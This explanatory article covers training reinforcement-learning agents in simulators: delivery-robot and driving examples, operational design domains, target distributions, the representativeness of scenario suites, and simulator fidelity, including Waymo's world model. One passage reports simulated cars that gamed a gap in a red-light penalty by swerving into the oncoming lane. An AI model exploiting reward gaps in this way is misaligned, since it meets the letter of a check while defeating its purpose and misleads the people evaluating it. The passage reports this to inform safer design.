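# Training Reinforcement Learning Agents in High-Fidelity Simulators and Measuring How Representative the Training Set Is

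## Simulated training and the claim that it represents real operation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Engineers use it to train agents that drive cars, control walking robots or operate software. Much of this training happens in a simulator, a computer model of the place where the agent will later work. Training produces a policy, the learned rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. When the policy performs well enough in the simulator, the engineers load it into the real machine.

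A simulator contains only the situations that someone put into it. Anyone who calls a simulator-trained agent safe is therefore also claiming, often implicitly, that those situations represent real operation well enough. This claim is hard to prove because nobody knows exactly how often each condition occurs in the real environment. Dangerous conditions are also rare, so they are easy to leave out and take a long time to count.

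### The training loop of a delivery robot

A small delivery robot shows how the training works. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanVerse*, trained a policy on simulated city streets and then ran it on a Coco, a four-wheeled sidewalk robot that carries parcels. Its task in training is to reach a goal 10 to 30 metres away without hitting anything. Five times a second it goes round the same loop:

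1. The agent receives an observation: a colour image of 135 by 240 pixels, and the position of the goal relative to the robot. It has no map.
2. The policy picks an action, a movement command that becomes a forward speed and a turning rate.
3. The simulator works out the next state, including where the robot now stands and whether it has touched anything.
4. The simulator issues a reward: 2,000 points for reaching the goal, minus 200 for a collision, and smaller amounts along the way for closeness to the target position and for heading towards it.

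An episode is one run from start to end. Here it lasts at most 60 seconds, or 300 turns of the loop, and a collision ends it early.

Every 32 steps, the training program updates the policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second output of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect from each state. PPO makes an action more likely in similar states if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The update has no incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its old value, which limits how much one lucky batch of runs can change the policy.

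PPO adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.99. An arrival 20 seconds away is 100 steps away, and 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37, so the 2,000 points for arriving count for roughly 730 now.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides this set-up into an environment and a task. The environment consists of the possible states and actions and a transition function P(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The task adds the reward, the discount, the end condition and an initial-state distribution, which determines how often episodes begin in each state. This division helps locate errors. Poorly chosen starting situations distort the initial-state distribution, while incorrect friction or steering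 distorts the transition function, and correcting one does not correct the other.

### Why engineers train in simulation

The most obvious reason to train in simulation is the number of steps required. PPO can need billions of samples to converge, according to *SLAC* (2025), a paper on training real robots. One robot making five decisions a second would have to drive non-stop for more than six years to collect a billion. Two-legged robots need tens of millions of interactions, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which would mean months of continuous operation, worn joints, and a person standing by to pick the robot up.

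Simulators greatly shorten this time. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor (GPU). One policy accumulated 57 years of driving and the other 630 years, the latter more than 20,000 times faster than real time. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, report 1.3 million agent-steps per second on a single GPU, or a billion steps in 13 minutes. They reach that speed by leaving out camera images and describing the world as positions, speeds and road geometry. The delivery robot steers by camera, so its training cannot leave out the images.

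Trial and error in the real world is also dangerous, because the agent learns by making mistakes. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, considered the common remedy of letting a robot learn in an isolated area where it can break nothing of value. They pointed out that if the robot is to work among people, an area without people does not represent its workplace. The robot therefore trains without the people whose presence makes its deployment risky.

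Recorded real driving has a milder form of the same defect. Wu and colleagues observe that most logged miles are routine lane-following, and that the situations that determine whether a vehicle is ready, such as aggressive cut-ins or near misses with pedestrians, rarely appear. A simulator can produce these situations on demand, but someone has to decide how many to produce.

### The training set is partly the agent's own work

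In supervised learning, the kind of training that teaches a program to label photographs, the training set is a file that is fixed before training starts, so anyone can count how many of its pictures show rain.

Reinforcement learning starts without such a file. The designer chooses scenarios, each specifying the place, the conditions, and the other actors and how they behave. For the delivery robot, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 32 city-tour videos as virtual streets and made five variants of each street with different objects and surfaces, giving 160 scenes. The robot gains experience by moving through these scenes in the simulator, and the parts it reaches depend on what it does.

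Suppose that 20% of the episodes contain a street crossing 20 metres from the start, and that a half-trained robot hits something before that point in nine episodes out of ten. The robot then reaches a crossing in only 2% of episodes, although the designer included one in 20%. Later in training the share may rise, or the robot may find a detour and stop visiting crossings. Held and colleagues write the distribution of visited states as p(s) and note that it depends on the policy, which changes with every update.

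The agent can also reach states that its designers did not anticipate. Sisask and colleagues penalised their simulated cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars avoided it by swinging into the oncoming lane. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy in CARLA, a separate driving simulator used for testing, and about 16% were of this kind. Reviewing the scenario list would not have revealed this manoeuvre, because it came from the policy and a gap in the reward.

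In self-play, agents train among copies of themselves, and more computing widens the range of states they visit. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents this as self-play's advantage over recorded data, which is costly to extend. But the traffic in that extra experience still drives like the agent. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) evaluated self-play policies at intervals during training, up to 100 billion agent-steps, both among copies of themselves and among cars that follow a simple scripted rule. Longer training did not by itself close the gap between results in the two settings.

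### The environment and the scenario suite

An environment must be specified before anyone can assess whether a set of scenarios represents it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "environment" in ISO 34503, its standard for automated road vehicles. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate safely. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions the system will meet where its owner deploys it.

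For the delivery robot, the ODD might be dry or wet pavements in daylight. If a company deploys it all year in a northern city, the TOD includes dark afternoons and snow. ISO requires measures to reduce the risk wherever the TOD extends beyond the ODD, such as enabling the vehicle to detect that it has left its ODD and stop safely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, assess scenarios only where the two domains overlap. This restriction is reasonable, but even a perfect score does not cover operation in snow or darkness.

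A scenario suite is the set of scenarios used for training or testing, and the frequency of each. Engineers judge it against a target distribution, which is the set of condition frequencies they use as a reference. Two important properties of a suite are easily confused. Coverage, which standards also call completeness, is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that appear in the suite at all. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the suite match the target distribution.

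A suite can have one without the other. The table below gives invented figures for the delivery robot. For simplicity, each trip involves exactly one of four conditions. The last column gives the chance that the robot fails on a trip with that condition.

| Condition on the trip | Share on the street | Even suite | Matched suite | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pavement | 70% | 25% | 70.1% | 0.01% |
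| Obstacle on the pavement | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Street crossing | 4.9% | 25% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Car reversing across the pavement | 0.1% | 25% | 0% | 20% |

The even suite covers every condition, but in proportions very different from those on the street. The robot fails on 5.3% of trips in the suite but would fail on only 0.10% on the street. This error is easy to correct by multiplying each condition's failure rate by its share on the street and adding the results. Designers therefore often over-represent hard cases on purpose, to get enough practice and test runs in them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built their example suite this way, with extra weight on bad weather, night and heavy traffic.

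The matched suite contains no reversing cars, although its proportions are far closer to the street's, with no share off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. It gives a failure rate of 0.081%, which seems close to the street rate. If the engineers also trained the robot on this suite, the robot has had no practice with reversing cars, and its chance of failure when it encounters one may be nearer 80% than 20%. At 80%, the street rate would be 0.16%, twice the measured rate, and the added failures would be collisions with cars. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the suite provides no failure rate for reversing cars.

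Repairing the even suite also requires a column whose exact values no real project knows. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the true TOD distribution as unknown, and engineers can only infer it from limited and possibly biased observations. An error in the 0.1% figure matters a good deal when a fifth of such trips fail.

### The safety claim and three mismatches

The claim at issue is that the system fails at a rate below a stated limit in a stated environment. Held and colleagues write this as E[d | π] ≤ D_safe, which means that the expected damage d under policy π must not exceed a chosen limit. Their example for a self-driving car is fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles. The claim has to specify the environment because the same policy fails at different rates in different cities. A safety case, the structured argument a developer makes for such a claim, therefore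 has to connect the failure rate to that environment.

Street tests alone seldom reach far enough. Liu and colleagues ran the Coco three times on each of 16 real routes that averaged about 25 metres, and it reached the goal without a collision in 77.1% of runs, or 37 out of 48. On a longer mission of 337 metres it finished with two human interventions. This is good evidence that the training carries over to real pavements, and the same policy beat every competing method that they tried on the robot. It also amounts to about a kilometre and a half of planned route. To support a limit of one collision per 1,000 kilometres, an operator would need thousands of kilometres without a collision. Most of the evidence has to come from simulated runs, and three mismatches can make those runs misleading:

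- the chosen scenarios differ from real conditions;
- the simulator differs from reality, even where the scenario is right;
- the states that the agent visits differ from the scenarios that the designer offered.

Better training scenarios can make a large difference by themselves. Liu and colleagues also used the same algorithm to train a policy on 160 scenes from an older generator, which arranges streets by fixed templates. On the same 16 real routes, the robot succeeded in 18.8% of runs with this policy, compared with 77.1% with the policy trained on streets rebuilt from video.

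A policy can fail because the simulator differs from reality, regardless of which scenarios it was trained on. When Sisask and colleagues moved their cars to CARLA, a simulator where steering and acceleration respond in a more complicated way, the cars made no meaningful progress. They coped only after the researchers varied the strength of both controls by up to 10% during training, without showing the policy the current setting. That move was between two simulators, and a real vehicle adds its own differences. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces what matters to the task, and it needs its own tests.

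A mismatch between the scenarios offered and the states visited is the easiest to overlook because it isn't visible in the scenario suite. An auditor who counts crossings in the suite finds the intended 20%, and could find the 2% only in a log of the episodes.

Engineers can't tell which of these caused a robot to fail on the street just by looking at the failure, so they have to change one thing and try again. On one of the 16 routes, a path between closely spaced lampposts, the Coco failed every time. Liu and colleagues filmed the path, built eight simulated copies of it, and continued training the policy in them. The robot then succeeded in 80% of runs. A policy trained on the eight copies alone never reached the goal and covered less of the route than the original policy had. The simulator was the same throughout, so missing scenarios are the most likely cause of the original failure,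 though the evidence comes from one route and one robot. The remedy also required knowing in advance where the robot would fail.

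## Describing the operating environment and setting a target distribution

The owner of a delivery robot can list the conditions it will meet and estimate how often each occurs, even without being able to foresee every spot where it will fail. Each category of conditions, such as "wet pavement, daylight, few pedestrians", is given a frequency, and these frequencies are the target distribution.

### From variables to categories

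Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) give a worked procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend.

A description of the operating environment starts with a list of variables. VerticalCAS has five: the height difference to the other aircraft, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. With a longer list, engineers would first merge variables that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that merging them does not hide a dangerous condition.

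The next step is to give each variable a range and divide each continuous range into bins. The height difference runs from 1,500 feet below to 1,500 feet above, in 100 bins of 30 feet. The time runs from 0 to 60 seconds in one-second bins. Each vertical speed has 32 bins, and the earlier advice has nine possible values. A category is one combination of these bins and values, so there are 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 categories.

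The number of categories grows quickly with the number of variables and values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five variables with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which gives 2⁵ = 32 categories. Ten variables with five values each would give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A million recorded trips would leave nearly 90% of those categories empty, even if no two trips fell into the same one.

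Stefani and colleagues cut their total to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the earlier advice. This narrows the scope by excluding cases that can occur, since real aircraft climb and descend towards each other.

They then look for dependencies that follow from physics. An aircraft limited to a vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute can close about 53 feet of height per second. They count a height difference of less than 100 feet as a conflict, so τ seconds before the closest approach, only differences up to about 100 + 53τ feet can lead to one. At 10 seconds the limit is roughly 630 feet, and from 26 seconds upwards it covers the whole range. They also remove pairs of aircraft whose height difference is growing. Together the two rules leave 76,416 categories. The height limit follows from what the aircraft can physically do, but removing separating pairs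 is less secure, because a pilot descending away from the other aircraft 40 seconds before the closest approach could still level off and climb back.

Removing a combination is even riskier when the decision is based on common sense. A robot in Tromsø, in northern Norway, could meet bright sun at eleven at night every June, though that combination looks impossible. Stefani and colleagues keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. They would remove one for being merely very unlikely only if the certifying authority agreed.

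Engineers also have to judge how wide to make the bins. Wide bins can hide dangerous conditions, and narrow ones multiply the categories. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes splitting a category until the failure rate is probably the same throughout it. For example, "wet pavement" is too coarse if the robot copes with damp paving but slides in standing water. Engineers learn these failure rates only by testing, and Wiesbrock concedes that they can hardly apply the rule systematically. In practice, they have to revise the categories as results come in.

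### When the ODD and the TOD overlap only in part

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions a system is designed to operate in, while the target operational domain (TOD) describes the conditions in the place where it will be used. ISO notes that either may be wider, and that each may contain conditions the other lacks.

Suppose the robot's operational design domain (ODD) is dry or wet pavements, in daylight, with slopes of up to 15%. A company then buys the robot for a flat northern city, where some trips involve snow or darkness, which are outside the ODD. If these make up 30% of the city's trips, the target distribution covers the other 70%, and the engineers rescale its frequencies to add up to 100%. Wet pavements in daylight, at 21% of all trips, become 30% of the target. Test runs on steep pavements are not included in the failure rate for this city, because it has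 no such pavements.

For the excluded 30%, the company can keep the robot in the depot or rely on the safe stop described earlier. ISO uses a separate term, the current operational domain, for the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. The distinction matters when a trip begins in daylight and ends at dusk. ISO also advises developers to test scenarios outside the ODD, so that nobody uses the system in situations it was not built for.

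### The input range of a learned component

The ODD usually describes a whole system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also uses the term for the conditions under which a single learned component is designed to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the system's boundaries do not always match those of the component's data.

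*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a DLR paper of August 2026 by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, examines VerticalCAS and a horizontal counterpart. It defines each network's operational design domain (ODD) by the network's input variables, omitting the scenery and weather that a traditional ODD would include. The horizontal network receives the other aircraft's distance (0 to 56,000 feet), bearing and relative heading (any angle), and speed (845 to 868 feet per second), along with the time to closest approach (0 to 55 seconds). Its own aircraft's speed is fixed at 865 feet per second. The analysis excludes the previous advice.

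A turboprop flying at 300 knots, about 506 feet per second, could be ordinary within the ODD of the whole system yet far outside the network's range. Conversely, an aircraft might be outside the ODD while every input to the vertical network stays within its limits, for example when ice on the wings weakens its climb. An engineer who checked only the inputs would miss this.

Even the ranges are a choice. In their April paper, the DLR researchers used a height range of 1,500 feet either way and a time range of 60 seconds for VerticalCAS. In August they used 2,800 feet and 40 seconds, and explained that the figures served to demonstrate the process. In a real project, such a change would alter every coverage figure calculated from the ranges.

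The delivery robot's policy receives camera images. Its engineers have to describe the street conditions that produce those images, such as snow and pedestrians, because ranges of pixel brightness would give little information about them.

### Where the frequencies come from

Once the categories exist, each needs a frequency. In the August paper, Stefani and colleagues work variable by variable and take the first source available in this order:

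1. **Real operating data.** Recordings depend on who operated the machine, where and when. If a company keeps its robots indoors on snowy days, its logs will contain almost no snow.
2. **A reference simulation.** Its frequencies come from the people who built it. The DLR's own simulated flights, written to produce near-collisions, cluster around small height differences. As a target they would make almost every encounter look like a near-collision.
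3. **A physical assumption.** The time to closest approach falls by one second every second, so a recorder that samples at a fixed rate finds all values about equally often. This holds only if the aircraft barely accelerate, and the range of values depends on when the recording starts.
4. **Expert judgement or existing standards.** Experts may favour smooth, familiar curves that understate unusual conditions. The DLR researchers assumed a bell curve for their aircraft's vertical speed, and they admit that such assumptions partly explain why some of their data failed the comparison with the target.
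5. **Undefined.** If none of these is available, they flag the variable for further investigation.

Where no credible information exists, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead start by giving every category the same probability, then update those probabilities with observations. This lets the analysis go ahead, but the starting probabilities depend on how the categories are divided. Rain starts at 50% if the categories are "dry" and "rain", but at 75% if rain is split into light, moderate and heavy. If nobody plans to collect observations, flagging the missing information is safer.

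Outside statistics, such as traffic surveys and weather archives, can fill some gaps, but their units may differ from those of the target distribution. For example, a weather archive gives the share of hours with rain, but the robot's target distribution is defined over trips. If it rains in 10% of hours and people order twice as many deliveries per hour when it rains, about 18% of trips take place in rain.

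### Why separate frequencies are not enough

A weather archive and a traffic survey don't show how often bad weather and city driving coincide. Multiplying the two frequencies gives the right answer only if weather and driving location are independent.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which 40% of driving is urban and 30% happens in adverse weather. If the two were independent, 12% of driving would be both, but their joint figure is 15% because bad weather is more common on the urban roads in their example. They treat time of day as independent of road and weather. The table below keeps their frequency for each condition, including 35% for night, but adds an invented link between night, road and weather.

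| Road, weather and time | Actual joint share | Share by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear, day | 31.5% | 27.3% |
| Highway, clear, night | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| Highway, adverse, day | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Highway, adverse, night | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Urban, clear, day | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Urban, clear, night | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Urban, adverse, day | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Urban, adverse, night | 9.0% | 4.2% |

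Both columns have 40% urban roads, 30% adverse weather and 35% night, so checking one variable at a time would show no difference. But multiplying these shares understates the proportion of trips that combine all three conditions by more than half. If a vehicle fails on 1% of those trips and 0.1% of all others, its true failure rate is 0.18%, but the multiplied shares would put it at 0.14%.

Based on the separate frequencies alone, that worst category could have any share from zero to 30%. Engineers therefore need some evidence about how the variables are related, though they don't need to measure every combination. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability table for each variable. In their network, road type influences weather and speed, and time of day influences traffic. Eight numbers are then enough to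 calculate all 32 frequencies, instead of the 31 needed to list them directly. With ten five-valued variables, each but the first depending on one other, a network needs 184 numbers instead of 9,765,624.

Those tables are tedious to maintain, because a new weather category changes every table that involves weather. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify the separate frequencies and describe each dependency with a simple function, and an algorithm calculates the tables. Any of these methods can omit a dependency. Where dependencies are poorly understood, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend varying the assumptions about them to see how much the result changes.

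### Natural, uniform or weighted towards danger

Even if the engineers have good estimates of how often everything occurs, they still have to decide whether their suites should follow those frequencies.

Natural frequencies are useful in testing because the average result then means what a user would take it to mean. Wiesbrock's example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could get this figure by reweighting the results, though Wiesbrock warns that they would then need to recalculate the statistical significance.

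Testing at natural frequencies provides little evidence about rare dangers. In the first section's delivery example, a car reverses across the pavement on 0.1% of trips, and the robot fails on a fifth of these. A natural test of 10,000 trips would contain about ten such cars and two failures. An average can also hide an unacceptable result for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train whose detection system misses light-skinned people on the track once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the required limit even though the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group and test each separately.

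A uniform suite gives every category the same number of runs. In testing, this shows where a system is weak even if nobody knows how often each category occurs naturally. In training, it suits a policy that will operate in several places with different conditions. But it uses runs on situations that hardly ever occur, and the mix of situations depends on how finely the engineers divided each variable.

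Weighting towards danger puts more scenarios where failures are likely or serious. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues multiply the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speeds by 1.15, and then rescale. In a suite of 1,600 scenarios, this raises the number that combine all five from about 27 to 51. For the reversing car, a weighting this mild would add only a few runs.

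The frequencies used in training affect what the agent learns to do as well as how much practice it gets. Suppose the delivery robot cannot see a reversing car until it is too late, and that slowing down at a driveway loses 10 points of reward but prevents the collision. Ignoring the discount, a collision loses 2,200 points, made up of the 200-point penalty and the 2,000 points the robot would have earned for arriving. At the natural frequency of 0.1%, keeping up speed loses only 2.2 points on average, so the robot learns not to slow down. If a car reverses in a quarter of training episodes, keeping up speed loses 550 points on average, and the robot learns to slow down every time.

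Over-representing a danger therefore works like increasing its penalty in the reward. This helps if the reward penalizes collisions too little, but too much could make the robot creep along and block the pavement. If the robot can see the car in time, it can learn to slow down only when necessary, and the extra episodes mainly give it practice.

Wiesbrock argues that training data should follow the same proportions as test data, because imbalance distorts what a system learns. His examples are image-recognition systems, but the driveway example shows that a similar distortion can occur in reinforcement learning, and why a designer might want it. The training and test suites can reasonably have different targets, because training has to produce a good policy and testing has to measure it. Engineers can reweight test results afterwards if they recorded both the natural and the chosen frequency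 of each category, but they can't adjust a finished policy for a different distribution without retraining it.

### Variables nobody listed

These counts cover only the attributes that the engineers listed. If they never thought of glare from glass shopfronts, the suite has no category for it and the target has no frequency. The suite can then match the target perfectly even if glare causes the robot to drive into a window. ISO accepts that no practical definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will cover every attribute or occurrence in a target operational domain (TOD), which is one reason it wants vehicles to have fallback manoeuvres.

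Data from real operation can reveal conditions that experts missed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) builds the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list of limits. Each recorded point gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The scores combine as α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, and a condition belongs to the ODD if α reaches a set threshold. For example, if two recorded points give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition belongs to the ODD, although neither point alone would have been enough. The method can also capture relationships between variables that nobody wrote down.

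The method answers only part of the objection. It works with the variables that someone chose to record, so it can find an unexpected combination of wind and temperature but not glare that no sensor measured. It also gives the boundaries of the conditions but not their frequencies, because repeated visits to the same conditions do not change the result. Finally, a record of where a machine has operated describes the environment, and it becomes an operational design domain (ODD) only once someone has decided that the machine can operate safely under those conditions.

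Engineers can also find a missing variable by checking whether failures cluster within a category. Suppose 2,000 of the robot's trips fall into the category "clear, daylight, few pedestrians" and 40 of them fail. If 30 of the failures come from 200 trips past glass shopfronts, the failure rate is 15% there and about 0.6% elsewhere. The missing variable is the presence of glass shopfronts, and the category needs splitting under Wiesbrock's stopping rule. The path between lampposts where the Coco failed every time may be a real example, with gap width as the missing variable.

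For this to work, the company has to keep the raw video, because a log of known categories would have no entry for shopfronts. It also needs enough failures to see a pattern, which is uncomfortable when each failure is a collision. Simulated failures can't fully replace real ones, because a simulator won't produce glare if its builders never thought of it. Statistical methods can estimate how many trips fall into categories not yet seen, but only if the listed variables can describe those categories.

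### Change over time and deployment in a new place

A target distribution describes a particular place during a particular period. It changes predictably with the seasons, so a year of recordings is better than one summer's. Other changes are harder to foresee, such as a new cycle lane, or pedestrians getting used to robots and no longer making way for them.

If only the frequencies of the categories change, engineers can keep each category's failure rate and recalculate the overall rate. In the first section's example, the robot fails on 0.10% of trips. Suppose the company sends it to a city where cars reverse across the pavement on 0.5% of trips instead of 0.1%, with correspondingly fewer clear trips. The same policy then fails on 0.18% of trips.

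The calculation assumes that each category means the same thing in both cities. A "street crossing" in the new city may have tram tracks, in which case the old failure rate doesn't apply. Developers can check this with new test runs in each category before the robot starts work. ISO recommends that developers compare the ODD with stakeholders' requirements for the operating environment before deployment, and it makes sense to repeat the comparison before moving the robot to another city.

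According to Christensen and colleagues, one advantage of their approach is that engineers can update the ODD as new data arrive. Updating the description of the environment this way is plainly useful, but updating the ODD this way is risky. If a robot strays into snow and happens to get home, the records will include a snowy trip. Engineers who then expand the ODD to include that trip are widening the claim of safe operation because of one lucky run.

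## Choosing a simulator and testing its fidelity

A target distribution gives the frequency of wet pavements and street crossings. The simulator then has to compute what the camera records, whether the wheels slip, and whether a pedestrian steps aside. No simulator does all of this accurately and fast enough for large-scale reinforcement learning, so engineers have to decide what to leave out.

### Four kinds of simulator

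An object-level simulator stores each road user as a box with a position, speed and heading, and moves the boxes with a few equations. In TerraZero, the driving simulator built by Wu and colleagues, cars and cyclists follow a bicycle model, which calculates the turn from the steering angle and the distance between the axles. Trucks follow the same model with sideways tyre forces added, and pedestrians move forward and turn. Such a simulator produces no images. The policy receives a pedestrian's exact position even when a parked van might hide them from a real camera, so it isn't trained to handle poor perception. TerraZero can add noise and hide some objects, but this setting is off by default.

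A physics and rendering engine, such as CARLA, computes the motion of solid objects and draws what a camera would record. It leaves out any object, surface or lighting effect that its builders did not model.

A reconstruction starts from recordings of a real place. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima et al., 2026) reconstructs a robot arm's workspace from a short hand-held video. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the video. The blobs have no weight or hardness, so DREAM simulates the physics separately, on a simple model of only the robot, the movable objects and a ground plane. The method assumes objects are rigid and the rest of the workspace stays still. Reconstructions also get worse away from the recorded viewpoints. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports that the images break down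 when the simulated route differs too much from the original drive.

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next observation from earlier observations and the agent's action. It can generate scenes that nobody modelled or filmed, but it has no equations to guarantee that a parked car keeps its length or that a braking car stops in a realistic distance.

### Speed against detail

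Wu and colleagues compare the speed of object-level simulators in agent-steps per second, where one agent-step moves one road user forward by one time step. A dagger marks a speed reported by the simulator's creators, and Wu and colleagues measured the rest on their own set-up.

| Simulator | One consumer GPU | One server GPU | Eight server GPUs | Road users | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
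| Nocturne | 2,000† | – | – | Vehicles | No |
| Waymax | – | 319,000† | – | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
| GPUDrive | 11,000 | 22,000 | – | Vehicles | No |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 745,000 | – | Vehicles | No |
| Gigaflow | – | – | 530,000† | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
| TerraZero | 560,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,800,000 | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |

Simulator speed depends heavily on the settings. GPUDrive reported about a million steps per second with many scenes running in parallel, about 45 times what Wu and colleagues measured for it in what they call a realistic configuration. They compared TerraZero and PufferDrive using the same set-up and found TerraZero 1.7 times as fast on a server GPU. The Waymax and Gigaflow figures come from other set-ups, so their ratios to TerraZero mean less. All the measurements also come from a company with its own simulator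 in the table.

TerraZero is both the fastest simulator in this table and among the most detailed, so more detail does not always mean less speed. The large loss of speed comes from rendering images. Wu and colleagues put CARLA's speed at tens of frames per second. At 30 frames per second, a billion frames would take more than a year on one machine, whereas TerraZero simulates a billion agent-steps in 13 minutes. A policy that uses object positions rather than images as input can be trained in an object-level simulator and then tested in a rendering engine.

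World models face the same limit. *ZYT-World* (2026), a world model for testing driving policies, must generate and decode its images within the policy's control period to run in real time. For a robot that decides five times a second, that period is 200 milliseconds.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 had learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, which are distance measurements that its cars take with laser pulses.

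Engineers can control a simulation with driving actions, for example to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the images and lidar readings that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

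Waymo claims the model can simulate events the company's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and that its scenes stay realistic on routes where a reconstruction would stop looking realistic. It also claims that a more efficient version runs longer scenes with far less compute and stays highly realistic.

The announcement illustrates these claims with video clips but, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out, contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites a long record on real roads. That record is evidence about the cars, which also rely on detailed maps and a separate layer that checks every planned path, so it can't show how closely the generated scenes match real ones.

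Published measurements of a comparable system give some reason to think that faster generation can reduce fidelity. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that also generates camera and lidar data together. Its faster version, which produces images in four steps, scored worse than the slower one on every lidar measure. Waymo may have avoided this loss, but it would need to publish similar measurements to show that.

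Waymo's demonstrations in February included a flooded suburban street. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed motorway work zones. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on world models and roadworks, warns against blaming the world model for such failures. A car may enter a work zone because it missed the signs, or because it saw them but prioritised avoiding another risk. Still, the recalls show that a company may be able to generate a type of scene that its cars cannot handle reliably.

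### Fidelity for a particular task

Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on what engineers use it for. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from the established practice of accrediting simulators, where the test is whether a simulator is faithful enough for a declared use. For example, TerraZero produces no images, which doesn't matter for a planner that receives positions from another program but rules it out for the delivery robot.

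Fidelity can be divided into three kinds. Sensor fidelity means that simulated cameras and lidar produce the readings real ones would. Dynamics fidelity means that the simulated machine moves as the real one would after the same command. Behavioural fidelity means that simulated people and vehicles act like real ones. A simulator can be good at one and poor at another, so each needs its own test.

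### Testing the sensors

Engineers can test simulated sensors by recreating a recorded situation in the simulator and comparing the simulated readings with the real ones. According to *ZYT-World*, the number of cameras, their projection and calibration, the resolution and the pixel statistics must match the production vehicle. If the simulated camera sits ten centimetres too high, for instance, the policy may misjudge distances even if the simulated street is realistic.

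Some pixel differences matter more than others, so *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) tests whether perception software can find vehicles and road areas in generated versions of scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. If the software finds a cyclist in the real image but misses them in the simulated one, the difference matters to the task. *WAM-Sim0.1* also uses a vision-language model to assess physical plausibility, but this is weaker evidence because the model's assessments also need validating.

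The usual measure of visual quality is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network turns each video into a list of numbers, and FVD measures how much the averages and spread of those numbers differ between generated and real videos. A low FVD means that the generated videos look realistic as a group, but it does not measure whether the simulated car turned left when the policy steered left.

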